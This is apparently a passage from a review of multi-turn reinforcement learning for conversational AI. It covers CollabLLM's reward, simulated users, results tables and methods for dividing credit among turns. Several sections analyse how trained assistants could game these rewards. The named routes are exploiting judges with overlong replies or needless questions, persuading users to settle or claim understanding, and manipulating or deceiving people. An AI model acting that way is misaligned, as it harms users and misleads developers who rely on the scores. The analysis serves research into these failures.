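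Suppose the assistant responds to a vague mathematics question by asking for a missing number. Two of three simulated continuations reach the right answer, after 600 and 800 tokens, and the judge gives both full marks for interactivity. Their scores are $1 - 0.3 + 1 = 1.7$ and $1 - 0.4 + 1 = 1.6$. The third fails to find the right answer, uses 1,000 tokens and gets 0.5 for interactivity, so it scores $0 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0$. The MR is the average, 1.1. If the third continuation had also found the right answer, the MR would have been 1.43. Whether one continuation succeeds can therefore change the MR by a third of a point, about as much as the average gap between the best and worst replies in the mathematics training data. Training on thousands of replies averages out some of this noise.

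GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user in these simulations. For the document task, it is instructed to start with vague or incomplete requests, make occasional mistakes, mention personal preferences and keep to its goal. It can see the finished article that the simulated user is meant to want, but must not copy from it. It ends the chat when it judges that it has reached its goal or that the assistant can't help further. Because the first request is vague or incomplete, the assistant has something to find out at the start of nearly every conversation, which suits a method meant to encourage questions.

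Wu and colleagues describe the MR as an estimate of a reply's causal effect. They say earlier multi-turn methods, including MTPO and REFUEL, learn only from correlations between replies and final results. That criticism doesn't fit REFUEL, which also continues the conversation from alternative replies to the same transcript. But the causal description does cover a reply's influence on the user, so the MR credits a reply for influencing the user in ways that raise the score within two turns.

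### Turning the scores into training

For the first stage, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o play the assistant. At each turn it wrote several replies, and the program ranked them by MR. The conversation continued from the top-ranked reply, reusing the first exchange of a continuation the program had already simulated. This produced 500 conversations of about five turns for each of three tasks.

The trained model is Llama 3.1 8B. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate the top-ranked replies. In offline DPO, it learns from pairs of higher- and lower-ranked replies to the same transcript. Some of the improvement from this stage may come from copying GPT-4o, a much stronger model, regardless of the reward used to rank the replies.

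In the second stage, the Llama model writes its own replies and the simulation scores them during training. One version further trains the SFT model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes replies more likely if they score better than expected and limits the size of each update. The other further trains the offline DPO model on new preference pairs. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), which reuses these tasks to test rewards for individual turns, describes CollabLLM as ordinary PPO with forward sampling.

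### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues tested the models on writing documents, coding and mathematics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the user. They measured documents by BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences between the assistant's text and the original article. For code they used the pass rate on tests, and for mathematics a judge model's check of the final answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated interactivity. The "prompted" model is the original Llama model with instructions to be proactive and ask questions. All figures are percentages:

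| Model | Documents: BLEU | Documents: interactivity | Code: pass rate | Code: interactivity | Maths: accuracy | Maths: interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 46.0 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 44.0 |
| Prompted | 35.0 | 62.0 | 11.0 | 33.7 | 12.5 | 46.0 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 68.0 | 11.7 | 42.0 | 13.5 | 58.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 40.7 | 13.0 | 52.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 82.0 | 12.3 | 46.7 | 15.5 | 50.0 |
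| Online DPO | 36.8 | 92.0 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.5 | 60.0 |

Online DPO raised the three task scores by 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points over the prompted model. Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5%, which looks large because the starting scores are low. In mathematics, four points on 200 problems would mean eight more correct answers, and the standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points. The consistency across tasks is better evidence, since all four trained versions beat the prompted model on all three tasks, although some versions build on others. Online DPO also shortened conversations, using 8% to 18% fewer tokens than the prompted model.

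Interactivity rose much more, by 14 to 30 points. Training directly rewarded a judge's rating of interactivity, so a higher rating from a judge shows that the optimisation worked, but not that people would find the assistant more engaging.

To see what looking ahead contributes, Wu and colleagues trained models for the document task with rewards that covered only the reply. One used a judge's rating of how helpful the reply was, another used the task score alone, and a third used all three terms with $w = 0$. They compared these models with ones whose rewards looked one, two or three turns ahead, and concluded that looking ahead improved task performance, efficiency and interactivity. But the gain in the documents themselves was small. All six models had BLEU scores between 36.5 and 37.3, so even those trained on immediate rewards scored higher than the prompted model's 35.0.

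A coding example shows more clearly why the window can matter. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words but leaves out most of the requirements. The original model writes a complete function that also converts everything to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The user later corrects it, but the final code is still wrong. CollabLLM asks which method of splitting to use and whether to handle errors, says that it will keep the punctuation unless told otherwise, and ends with code that passes every test. When Wu and colleagues scored the two opening replies, the helpfulness judge rated the complete function higher, but both replies got a task score of zero because one was wrong and the other contained no code yet. The MR was much higher for the questions, especially with a window of two or three turns. CollabLLM also asked for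 the version number of a software library, which wasn't useful because the user didn't know it.

### Asking when the question is already clear

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the habit of asking carries over to a new task, without further training. In Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories, some questions are ambiguous. After a story about a trip to the zoo with grandparents, for instance, "Where did they go when they left?" might refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents leaving the child. The right action is to ask for clarification if the question is ambiguous and to answer if it is clear. The table shows how often each model chose the right action:

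| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 90.4% | 53.3% |
| CollabLLM (online DPO) | 52.8% | 72.3% | 62.6% |

CollabLLM asks necessary questions far more often than the original model, but it also has a higher rate of unnecessary questions, at 28% compared with 10%. Wu and colleagues describe its accuracy on clear questions as high and emphasise its better average accuracy.

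That average weights ambiguous and clear questions equally. CollabLLM gains 36.6 points on the ambiguous ones and loses 18.1 on the clear ones, so it makes more correct choices overall only if more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous. This calculation also treats a wrong guess and an unnecessary question as equally bad. A wrong guess is much worse when the user asks about a medical dose, but an unnecessary question may be more annoying when the request is simple and factual.

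*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for deciding when to clarify, counts extra turns against a model's score. K2-Think V2, one of the models tested, had a relatively high success rate but a strongly negative overall score because it took too many turns. The tests also showed that simple changes to a model's instructions can shift the balance between understanding the user and saving time, so a developer could adjust how often a model asks without retraining it.

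### The study with 201 participants

To test whether gains with simulated users carry over to people, Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an AI assistant. Each person worked with the original Llama model, a prompted version of it or CollabLLM, without knowing which. They rated the conversation after every three exchanges, and the document and the whole interaction at the end, on scales from 1 to 10.

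The paper reports a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, since 56.9% of participants rated their document "very good" with CollabLLM and 39.3% did with the original model. Those percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people, which would give the gap a standard error of about nine points and put it roughly on the border of statistical significance. Average ratings differed less. Microsoft's *CollabLLM* announcement reports gains over the best baseline of 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction.

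Participants also spent 10.4% less time (about two minutes) with CollabLLM than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the prompted model. But everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the difference may come from quicker exchanges, perhaps because there was less to read. The study can't show whether people would have finished in fewer exchanges if they had been free to stop.

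Other instructions may have favoured an assistant that asks questions. After participants wrote notes about their topic, the researchers told them not to paste all the notes into the chat at once. The researchers also asked them to engage thoughtfully, for example by answering the assistant's questions. These instructions made people behave more like the simulated user, who starts vaguely and explains when asked. Someone who normally gives a full description at the start would probably find clarifying questions less useful.

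In the written comments, one participant liked CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of", while another said it had asked for information they had already given. Others found that it lacked up-to-date knowledge, that its writing could be bland, or that they had to do extra work to make the text personal. One participant complained more strongly about repetition in the prompted model, saying it kept asking the same questions. Users of the original model had the opposite complaint, and one said it agreed with nearly everything and never started a discussion. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the other two rose over time.

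### What the score rewards

The four questions about a training method have fairly reassuring answers here. The simulated user responds to the assistant, so the assistant can influence it, but programs and outside judges, rather than the user, score the conversation. The goal is fixed beforehand, and the reward extends only two turns ahead.

Keeping the user's goal fixed matters most, because the agent then can't raise its task score by talking the user into wanting something else. Persuading the user that a rough draft is enough doesn't raise the score either, since the program still compares the draft with the finished article.

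The length penalty can bring back some of the reward for persuasion, though. Suppose a user wants one more revision of a 700-token document. Writing it out again lowers the reward by 0.07, so if interactivity stays the same, the revision has to raise BLEU by seven points to make up for that, which is more than the difference between the original model and the best trained one. The assistant could score higher by convincing the user that the document is already good enough, because a satisfied user ends the chat. The simulated user may be hard to convince, since it has the finished article to compare with, but a real user often has no finished version to check against.

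The same penalty discourages the assistant from keeping users talking for no reason, but its effect is limited. In mathematics it stops growing at 2,000 tokens, and the assistant's replies alone averaged 2,370 tokens per test conversation even after online DPO. Tokens more than two turns after a reply also fall outside the window, so they don't count against that reply.

The interactivity rating pulls the other way. The judge gives its top mark to an assistant that is very engaging, asks all relevant questions and greatly improves the user's understanding. Its instructions say to ignore whether the answers are correct when rating interactivity. Two conversations with invented scores show how this can change the ranking:

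| Conversation | Task score | Length penalty | Interactivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| More engaging | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Training would favour the engaging conversation, although it serves the user's stated goal less well. A gain in interactivity offsets an equal loss on the task. A rise of 0.5 in interactivity also offsets the penalty for 1,000 extra tokens in coding and mathematics, and 5,000 in documents.

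The published results suggest that interactivity may account for most of the gain in the score in practice. On documents, online DPO raised BLEU by 0.018 over the prompted model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its shorter conversations added another 0.018 to the score. Interactivity rose by 0.30. If we put these averages directly into the formula, interactivity accounts for about nine tenths of the total gain. This is a rough estimate, because training scored shorter stretches of conversation and may have scaled the terms differently.

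A model can raise its interactivity rating by exploiting the judge, without changing the user. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to imitate people in conversation, using a small language model as the judge. The models learned to write overlong messages and ask superfluous clarifying questions, which worked less well on a stronger judge. When Baldo and colleagues trained their counselling model over several turns, the patterns it exploited included asking several questions in a single reply. *CollabBench* (2026), which trains agents to cooperate on tasks, tries to prevent this by checking how much an agent communicates against separate judgements of quality, so that "excessive but uninformative communication" earns less.

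A model could also raise its rating by influencing what the user writes. As with the lessons in Education Dialogue, the judge may give a higher rating when the user writes "now I finally understand", whether or not the user has understood anything. Wu and colleagues report no test that distinguishes real understanding from claims of it, so it is unknown whether their models learned to elicit such messages without explaining anything well.

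The simulated document-writer's goal is also fully specified from the start, so the assistant's questions only bring out information that is already there. Real people often work out what they want during the conversation, as Wu and colleagues point out in their introduction, and the participant who praised the assistant for raising new ideas was probably describing something like this. In training, a suggestion scores well on the task if it brings the text closer to the reference article. With a real user, a suggestion may change the user's goal, and the training doesn't teach the assistant when that is welcome.

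### Retraining with the same reward

Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer (2026) have since reused the CollabLLM reward in *CollabSciReM*, which trains models for conversations about scientific research. They generated 8,620 conversations from 700 pairs of research questions and methods, and used GPT-5 mini to score the conversations. They then trained four Llama and Qwen models on the results, first by imitation and then with a preference method related to DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same conversations with their own reward, which adds ratings for justification, logical flow and novelty.

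The CollabLLM reward made replies much shorter. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from 1,644 tokens per answer to 479, and its accuracy rose from 22.6% to 30.0%. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers also got shorter, but its accuracy barely changed, from 29.5% to 29.0%. On TheoremQA, which tests university-level mathematics, both models did worse after training.

Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that a general reward for collaboration makes answers shorter and less scientifically rigorous. Their best evidence is a comparison in which both trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 474 tokens per turn, so neither had an advantage in length. A judge model preferred the version trained with the scientific reward in 65.3% of conversations. However, the scientific versions usually lost to the original models and at best tied with them. The original models' replies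 were 1.6 to 3.1 times as long, and judges tend to prefer longer answers, so it is hard to tell how much the training reduced quality.

Their experiments also show how much the weights matter. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the CollabLLM reward with the weights from their own method, answers on GPQA Diamond grew from 479 to 1,295 tokens and accuracy fell from 30.0% to 22.7%, about what it was before training. When they removed the length and format terms from the scientific reward, answers averaged 1,966 tokens, longer than before any training, and accuracy was 23.1%. Without a penalty for length, a reward based on judges' ratings can easily lead to long answers that are no more accurate.

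Developers who use the public code should therefore check its settings. verl's *Recipe* (2025), an implementation that the CollabLLM paper's first author helped to write for a reinforcement learning library, gives accuracy and interactivity equal weight in its mathematics example. But its penalty is only 0.0001 per token, a fifth of the paper's rate, so the same rise in interactivity can offset the penalty on five times as much text.

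Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, used the CollabLLM method on Qwen3.5-2B to study something else, whether a model has learned how a user might react to its replies. They let the model answer a question and then had it write the user's next message. A judge checked whether that message responded to the answer or merely repeated the question or continued in the assistant's voice. The training used about 5,000 multi-turn examples built from 200 difficult mathematics problems:

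| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K | Realistic user replies, IFBench | Realistic user replies, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9% | 1.0% | 36.7% |
| SFT | 40.3% | 48.0% | 54.4% |
| PPO | 67.4% | 10.0% | 46.5% |

IFBench tests whether models follow instructions, and HealthBench contains conversations about health. Imitation made the user messages much more realistic but lowered the model's mathematics score by over 20 points, a drop that Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute to forgetting or overfitting. PPO improved realism less but slightly raised accuracy.

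Neither version was trained to write the user's side, so the change is a side effect of training the assistant for conversations. Anticipating reactions better could help a model explain things more clearly, and it could also help it steer people. The test checks only whether a message is a plausible response. It doesn't measure whether the message matches what a particular person would say, or whether the model explains things more clearly or steers people. Shekkizhar and colleagues call their training experiment preliminary.

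In the CollabLLM paper's impact statement, Wu and colleagues present their work as a safer alternative to AI that acts without people. They argue that models trained to ask for help and confirmation leave more room for human oversight, which could catch false claims, bias and unsafe language, and that this would be especially valuable in medicine. They also describe participants' privacy protections and pay, and promise a safety assessment before releasing the models. Neither the statement nor the appendices discuss whether rewarding interactivity could encourage an assistant to influence its users or keep them engaged longer than they need. Gaddipati and colleagues warn that researchers may rely too heavily on the assistant's answers, but they attribute that risk to errors in the answers, not to the reward.

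## Dividing a conversation's reward among its turns

CollabLLM scores each reply by simulating what follows, which takes a lot of compute. It takes less to hold each conversation once, score it at the end, and then work out how much each turn contributed to the score. Researchers have tried dividing the score equally among the turns, estimating each turn's contribution with a value model, asking a judge, and inferring the contributions from many final scores.

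### One score for every turn

Equal credit is the simplest option, and developers usually apply it through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, describe a direct adaptation of GRPO as the widely used method for multi-turn training. The policy holds several conversations from the same opening, and conversation $i$ receives a final reward $R_i$. Its advantage measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

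$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

Training makes everything the assistant wrote in a conversation more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. GRPO also limits the size of each update, as PPO does.

Suppose a group of four conversations has final rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. In one of the successful conversations, the assistant guesses wrongly, apologises, asks what the user meant and then gives the right answer. The wrong guess receives the same advantage of 1 as the question that led to the right answer. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) criticise training on outcomes alone for this reason in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*. They also note that when all the conversations in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, so the group provides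 nothing to learn from.

The mistakes average out over many conversations, because wrong guesses appear more often in the failed ones. But this takes more conversations when each has more turns. If every turn affects the final score equally and independently, the effect of one reply reaches two standard errors after about 16 conversations of five turns each, or about 76 conversations of twenty turns.

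Conversations in a group also diverge. By the fourth turn, one assistant may be talking to a cooperative user who has explained everything, and another to a user who is about to leave. *RTPO* (2026) argues that the advantage of a whole conversation is not a valid measure of one turn, because it mixes the turn's effect with the situation before it and chance events after it. REFUEL avoids mixing in the earlier situation by comparing two replies to the same transcript. Doing that at every turn would be impractical because, as *MICA* points out, the number of branches grows exponentially. Three alternatives at each of six turns lead to 729 endings.

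GRPO compares conversations using one number for each, so rewards given at individual turns must be combined. *UserRL* (2025), a framework for training with simulated users, lets developers choose how to combine them. A plain sum measures total progress, while another option gives more weight to early progress.

### A value for each turn

Turn-PPO, like MTPO, bases each reply's credit on changes in a value model's prediction of the final reward:

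$$\delta_h = r_h + \gamma V(s_{h+1}) - V(s_h), \qquad A_h = \delta_h + \gamma\lambda A_{h+1}$$

$V(s_h)$ is the prediction before reply $h$, and $r_h$ is any reward that arrives at that turn. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage depends on what happened later rather than on the value model's next prediction. Suppose the predictions before three replies are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, the final reward is 1, and there is no discounting. With $\lambda = 0$, the replies get 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, so the second counts as a mistake even though the conversation succeeded. With $\lambda = 1$, they get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, because each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before that reply. A high $\lambda$ makes the estimates noisier but less dependent on the value model's accuracy.

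Ordinary PPO for language models treats every token as a separate step. In a conversation, most steps add one token, but the step after a reply adds a whole message that the model didn't write. Li and colleagues argue that mixing these two kinds of step makes the value model harder to train, so Turn-PPO treats each complete reply as one step.

They tested it on a simulated shopping site and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. GRPO training often collapsed suddenly, and PPO was more stable. Neither environment contains a user, and people's responses may be much harder to predict than a shopping site's.

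### A judge that decides which turns mattered

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, ask a language model to assign the credit. They use Sotopia, the role-played social situations from the SDPO experiments. GPT-4o first plays both parties. Once a conversation is over, it reads the whole transcript, scores how far one party achieved its private goal, and rates how important each of that party's utterances was. If the goal score is $G$ and the importance of utterance $h$ is $\alpha_h$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the utterance's reward is

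$$r_h = \alpha_h\, G$$

Yu and colleagues can't train the agent directly on these rewards, because a new reply has no later conversation for GPT-4o to read. Instead, they train a reward model to predict the rewards from the transcript up to and including the reply, then run GRPO on single replies. The policy therefore learns from later turns only through the reward model's predictions.

They compared several ways of assigning credit on 14 difficult situations. The partner was a model trained only to imitate GPT-4o, which was also the starting point for the agent:

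| Training | Goal score (0–10) |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 |
| Full score to every utterance | 5.61 |
| Full score to the most critical utterance, nothing to the rest | 6.64 |
| Shares that add up to the score | 6.74 |
| Independent weight for each utterance | 7.21 |
| Independent weights for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |

Giving every utterance the full score made the agent worse than it was before reinforcement learning, and only independent weights improved it. The instructions may partly explain the third row, because they call for the most critical utterance whether its effect was good or bad. A blunder that held the goal score to 3 could then receive a reward of 3 while every sensible utterance received nothing.

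The judge's hindsight also matters. When GPT-4o rated each utterance without seeing what came next, the final agent scored only 6.69. With hindsight, the judge can see how the other party reacted, and its instructions define effective utterances as those that "lead to a positive response from the other agent". The judge is also told to rate how critical an utterance was, not how good. Yu and colleagues observe that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal. Under these instructions, a misleading claim that worked would probably receive a high weight.

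The judge scores conversations on seven dimensions, taken from *SOTOPIA* (2023), the original benchmark. Only three enter the final reward, and they differ in how directly they depend on the other party's state:

| Dimension | Is it a state of the other party? | In the final reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Often, as when the goal is to persuade a friend to watch a comedy | Yes |
| Relationship, including the agent's reputation | Largely, since it depends on what the other party feels and thinks | Yes |
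| Knowledge | No, it is what the agent learns, though the other party may have to reveal it | Yes |
| Secrets | Partly, since a leak changes what the other party knows | No |
| Material benefits | No, though they may require the other party's agreement | No |
| Believability and social rules | No, they concern the agent's conduct | No |

Training on the three rewarded dimensions lowered the score for keeping secrets, which was not rewarded. Across all 90 situations, that score fell from −0.09 to −0.61, on a scale from 0 down to −10. It was −0.06 when the reward covered only the goal. Confiding in someone can build a relationship, which might explain the difference, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

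Yu and colleagues argue that the gains are not reward hacking, because the agent also improved with five different partner models and five different judge models. Human raters, who read 28 conversations per method, also scored it above an earlier method, 5.89 to 5.41. But they saw almost no benefit from adding relationship and knowledge to the goal reward, scoring the agent 5.89 with them and 5.80 without, whereas GPT-4o scored it 7.81 and 7.21. Since imitation training, the agent's utterances had grown from 37 words to 77, and conversations from 14 turns to 20. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of richer interaction, but the added length may also have raised the judges' scores.

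Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, ask whether such agents learn social reasoning or only "shortcut utterances" that raise the score. Their judge rates progress towards the goal before and after each utterance, and the reward depends on how much of the remaining distance the utterance covered. Moving from 4 to 7 out of 10, for example, covers half of it. When several candidate replies get similar ratings, the differences may only reflect the judge's inconsistency, so they instead reward each reply for how well it follows a strategy the agent wrote down beforehand. This makes the agent's plan visible, but the plan could still be to wear someone down.

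### Turn scores inferred from final rewards

*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* introduces ITPO, which needs no judge to rate the turns. It trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, alongside the policy and uses the log ratio familiar from DPO. The score of turn $h$ is the sum over the tokens in the assistant's reply:

$$S_h = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{h,t} \mid s_h,\, y_{h,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{h,t} \mid s_h,\, y_{h,<t})}$$

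Here $y_{h,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the reply and $y_{h,<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Training fits the total of the turn scores to the final reward $R$, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[R \log \sigma\Big(\sum_h S_h\Big) + (1-R)\log\Big(1 - \sigma\Big(\sum_h S_h\Big)\Big)\Big]$$

No labels show how much of the reward each turn should get. Training fits the same set of probabilities to thousands of final rewards, so replies that occur mostly in successful conversations get higher scores. The token scores for identical words rose and fell as training went on, but the sums of the token scores settled quickly.

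The size of the turn scores still fluctuates during training. A normalised version therefore uses them only to divide the final reward:

$$w_h = \frac{\exp(S_h/\eta)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j/\eta)}, \qquad r_h = w_h R$$

Suppose three turns score 2, 1 and 0, the temperature $\eta$ is 1, and the final reward is 0.8. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the turns receive 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. A lower temperature concentrates the reward on the highest-scoring turn. At 0.4, the value used in the experiments, the first turn would get 0.73, the second 0.06 and the third 0.005.

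The policy then learns by comparing each turn's share with the shares at the same turn in other conversations from the same opening. If a second conversation also ends with 0.8 but has its turn scores reversed, equal credit would give every turn the same share in both, and the policy would learn nothing from comparing them. With ITPO, the first reply of the first conversation gets 0.46 more than its counterpart in the second, and the last reply gets 0.46 less. This is useful if the scores correctly identify the turns that mattered, but if they are wrong, the policy learns from differences in credit that don't reflect what the replies contributed.

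In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-3B was the assistant and a 14B model from the same family played the user. The mathematics and document tasks came from CollabLLM. In the medical task, a simulated patient describes symptoms vaguely, and the assistant asks questions before giving a diagnosis and advice. These are the results when training subtracts the average of the other conversations in the group, a method called RLOO:

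| Credit for each turn | Maths accuracy | Document BLEU | Medical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.81 | 24.97 | 25.52 |
| Same score for every turn | 29.06 | 37.35 | 65.12 |
| Random shares | 30.00 | 37.81 | 63.15 |
| Shares assigned by a judge | 28.87 | 42.34 | 66.77 |
| Separate score for every token | 29.75 | 40.95 | 61.42 |
| ITPO | 29.06 | 44.59 | 68.43 |
| ITPO, normalised | 32.50 | 44.83 | 69.24 |

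The normalised version was best on all three tasks, with the clearest gain on documents. In mathematics, random shares beat both the judge and plain ITPO, so differences of about a point there probably mean little. The paper's headline improvement of 34.4% in mathematics is in a combined score that penalises length, and more than half of that gain came from shorter replies.

The experiments also included PPO with a value model trained on the final reward. It scored 40.57 on documents, ahead of equal credit, but only 26.81 in mathematics and 58.41 on the medical task. A value model evidently does not always help when a simulated user supplies half of the conversation. Using normalised ITPO rewards raised the scores to 45.16 on documents, 27.15 in mathematics and 62.44 on the medical task.

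### Credit from the user's reaction

Zhao and colleagues score each of the agent's turns by the user's next message. Their method, feedback-aware credit assignment (FACA), trains customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and operate tools such as a booking system. With each reply, the simulated user also produces a private label for what it is doing. The label counts as +1 if the user confirms, closes the conversation or reveals requested information, 0 if the reply is vague, and −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes their mind. FACA compares these labels across conversations and adds the result, at half weight, to the advantage from the final outcome.

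Compared with GRPO on outcomes alone, average success across nine test domains rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8B model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14B model. The improvement appeared in all three training runs at each size, although much of it came from telecom support. When Zhao and colleagues randomised the plus and minus signs for the 8B model, the gain in telecom disappeared, so the content of the reactions matters.

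ITPO only divides the final reward among turns, while FACA also adds a reward for agreement and a penalty for objections. An agent that rightly refuses a refund may provoke a challenge and lose credit for that turn, while one that sounds certain enough to discourage questions gains credit. Zhao and colleagues state that their added reward is not potential-based shaping, a type of extra reward that cancels out over a whole episode and so leaves the best policy unchanged. They cap its weight so that the checked outcome dominates, which they say reduces the risk of reward hacking but doesn't remove it.

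### Models that score whole conversations

When a conversation has no correct answer to check, the final reward to be divided among its turns usually comes from a reward model that reads the conversation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, found that in the standard preference data used to train such models, the two conversations in a pair usually differ only in their last reply. A model trained on these pairs therefore sees few examples of an assistant that contradicts itself or gradually loses track of a request.

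MUSIC creates pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. It takes the beginning of an existing conversation and continues it twice, for up to five turns, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both the user and the assistant. In one version the assistant answers normally. In the other, it makes up a slightly different request at every turn and answers that one well, so its replies are fluent but don't address what the user asked. The researchers trained one reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on about 73,000 ordinary pairs, and another on those plus 31,000 MUSIC pairs.

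The researchers tested each model by having it choose the best of two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini preferred the conversations selected by the MUSIC model, and the MUSIC model's lead generally grew with the number of candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test, also rose, from 85.7% to 87.2%. Gemini both wrote the extra training conversations and judged the results, so some of the advantage may reflect its own preferences. The researchers recommend testing with people.

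Pairs that differ over several turns also contain different user messages. A user whose question goes unanswered is likely to repeat it, and a reward model may learn to treat the repetition as a sign of a bad conversation. It often is one, but penalizing repetition would also reward the policy for making users stop asking.

### Faster learning, including of influence

The four questions about a training method separate these systems mainly by who does the scoring:

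| | Sotopia-RL | ITPO | FACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user's messages respond? | Yes in the conversations GPT-4o labels, but new replies get a predicted reward | Yes, a simulated user answers | Yes, a simulated user answers |
| Who scores the conversation? | GPT-4o, reading both sides | A program or judge with the correct answer | A check of the final result, plus the user's own reactions |
| Is the goal fixed beforehand? | Yes, but it may be to change the other party's mind | Yes, and the assistant can't see it | The required result is, but the reactions follow the user |
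| How far ahead does the reward look? | To the end of the labelled conversation | To the end, after at most five or six turns | To the end for the result, one message for the reaction |

In ITPO's medical task, an assistant that convinces the patient of a wrong diagnosis scores zero, so dividing the score among the turns cannot reward the persuasion. If the final reward were the patient's satisfaction, the same persuasion could earn a high score. When the shares add up to the final reward, dividing it doesn't change which outcomes are rewarded, but it does change how quickly the policy can learn which replies earn the reward.

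Suppose the assistant that persuades a grant applicant to accept a rough draft does so in the second of five turns, and the conversation receives a final rating of 0.9. Equal shares give each turn 0.18. If the second turn has a score of 2 and the others have 0, normalised ITPO at a temperature of 1 gives the second turn 0.58 and each of the others 0.08. Training can then reinforce the persuasive reply more strongly than the routine ones.

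Developers could also use these scores to choose which replies to inspect. They could read the highest-scoring reply from each of a few hundred conversations and check whether it gathered information, explained something or persuaded the user. ITPO's developers suggest that turn scores could help experts monitor a system. They had three experts pick the best and worst reply in each of 32 conversations, and the normalised scores matched 48 of the 64 choices, compared with about 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3 Pro matched 58, so a separate judge may be a better guide to which replies to inspect. But the experts rated the quality of the replies, and a high score doesn't show whether a reply succeeded by informing the user or by manipulating them. Yu and colleagues, whose agents are rewarded for persuading people, warn that deployed social agents may manipulate or deceive in ways that current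 tests miss.

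## Rewards based on the user's emotions or personal profile

FACA rewards a result that a program checks and adds a small reward for the user's agreement. Emotional support has no result that a program can check, so some developers use the user's mood as the whole reward. Others reward an assistant for learning what kind of person the user is. Both rewards depend directly on the user's state.

### A simulated user's mood as the reward

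Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a 7B model to comfort people, using a simulated user's final mood as the reward. The simulator is SAGE, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* to test models. SAGE is a language model with a persona, a background story and a hidden intention, such as wanting praise or help to reflect.

The mood score $e_h$ runs from 0 to 100. After each reply, the simulator works out what the assistant meant, whether the reply fits the hidden intention, and what the character thinks and feels about it. It then changes the score by up to 10 points in either direction and writes the next message in the new mood. A user who reaches 100 says thank you and leaves, and one whose mood gets very low breaks off the conversation. The reward is the final score divided by 100:

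$$e_h = e_{h-1} + \Delta_h, \quad -10 \le \Delta_h \le 10, \qquad r(\tau) = \frac{e_H}{100}$$

Suppose a user's score starts at 40 and four replies change it by +8, −5, +10 and +10. The final score is 63, so the reward is 0.63. The simulator's instructions define the score as a mixture of emotion and participation, meaning how much the character enjoys the conversation and how engaged they are in it. A user can therefore end with a high score even if the problem they came with has not improved.

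Wang and colleagues call this reward verifiable because readable reasoning steps lead to every change in the score. But a language model writes those steps, and there is no outside fact to check them against. The main evidence that the scores are realistic is their correlation of 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of helping relationships. DeepSeek-V3, which also plays the simulated user by default, filled in the questionnaire from that user's inner thoughts. The correlation therefore shows that the simulator's moods match its written thoughts, not that they match real people's feelings.

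The trained models improved greatly by this measure. In the "thinking" versions, the model plans each reply before writing it:

| Model | Average final mood | Users who reached 100 | Users who ended below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| PPO | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |
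| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not trained this way | 82.4 | 55% | 4% |

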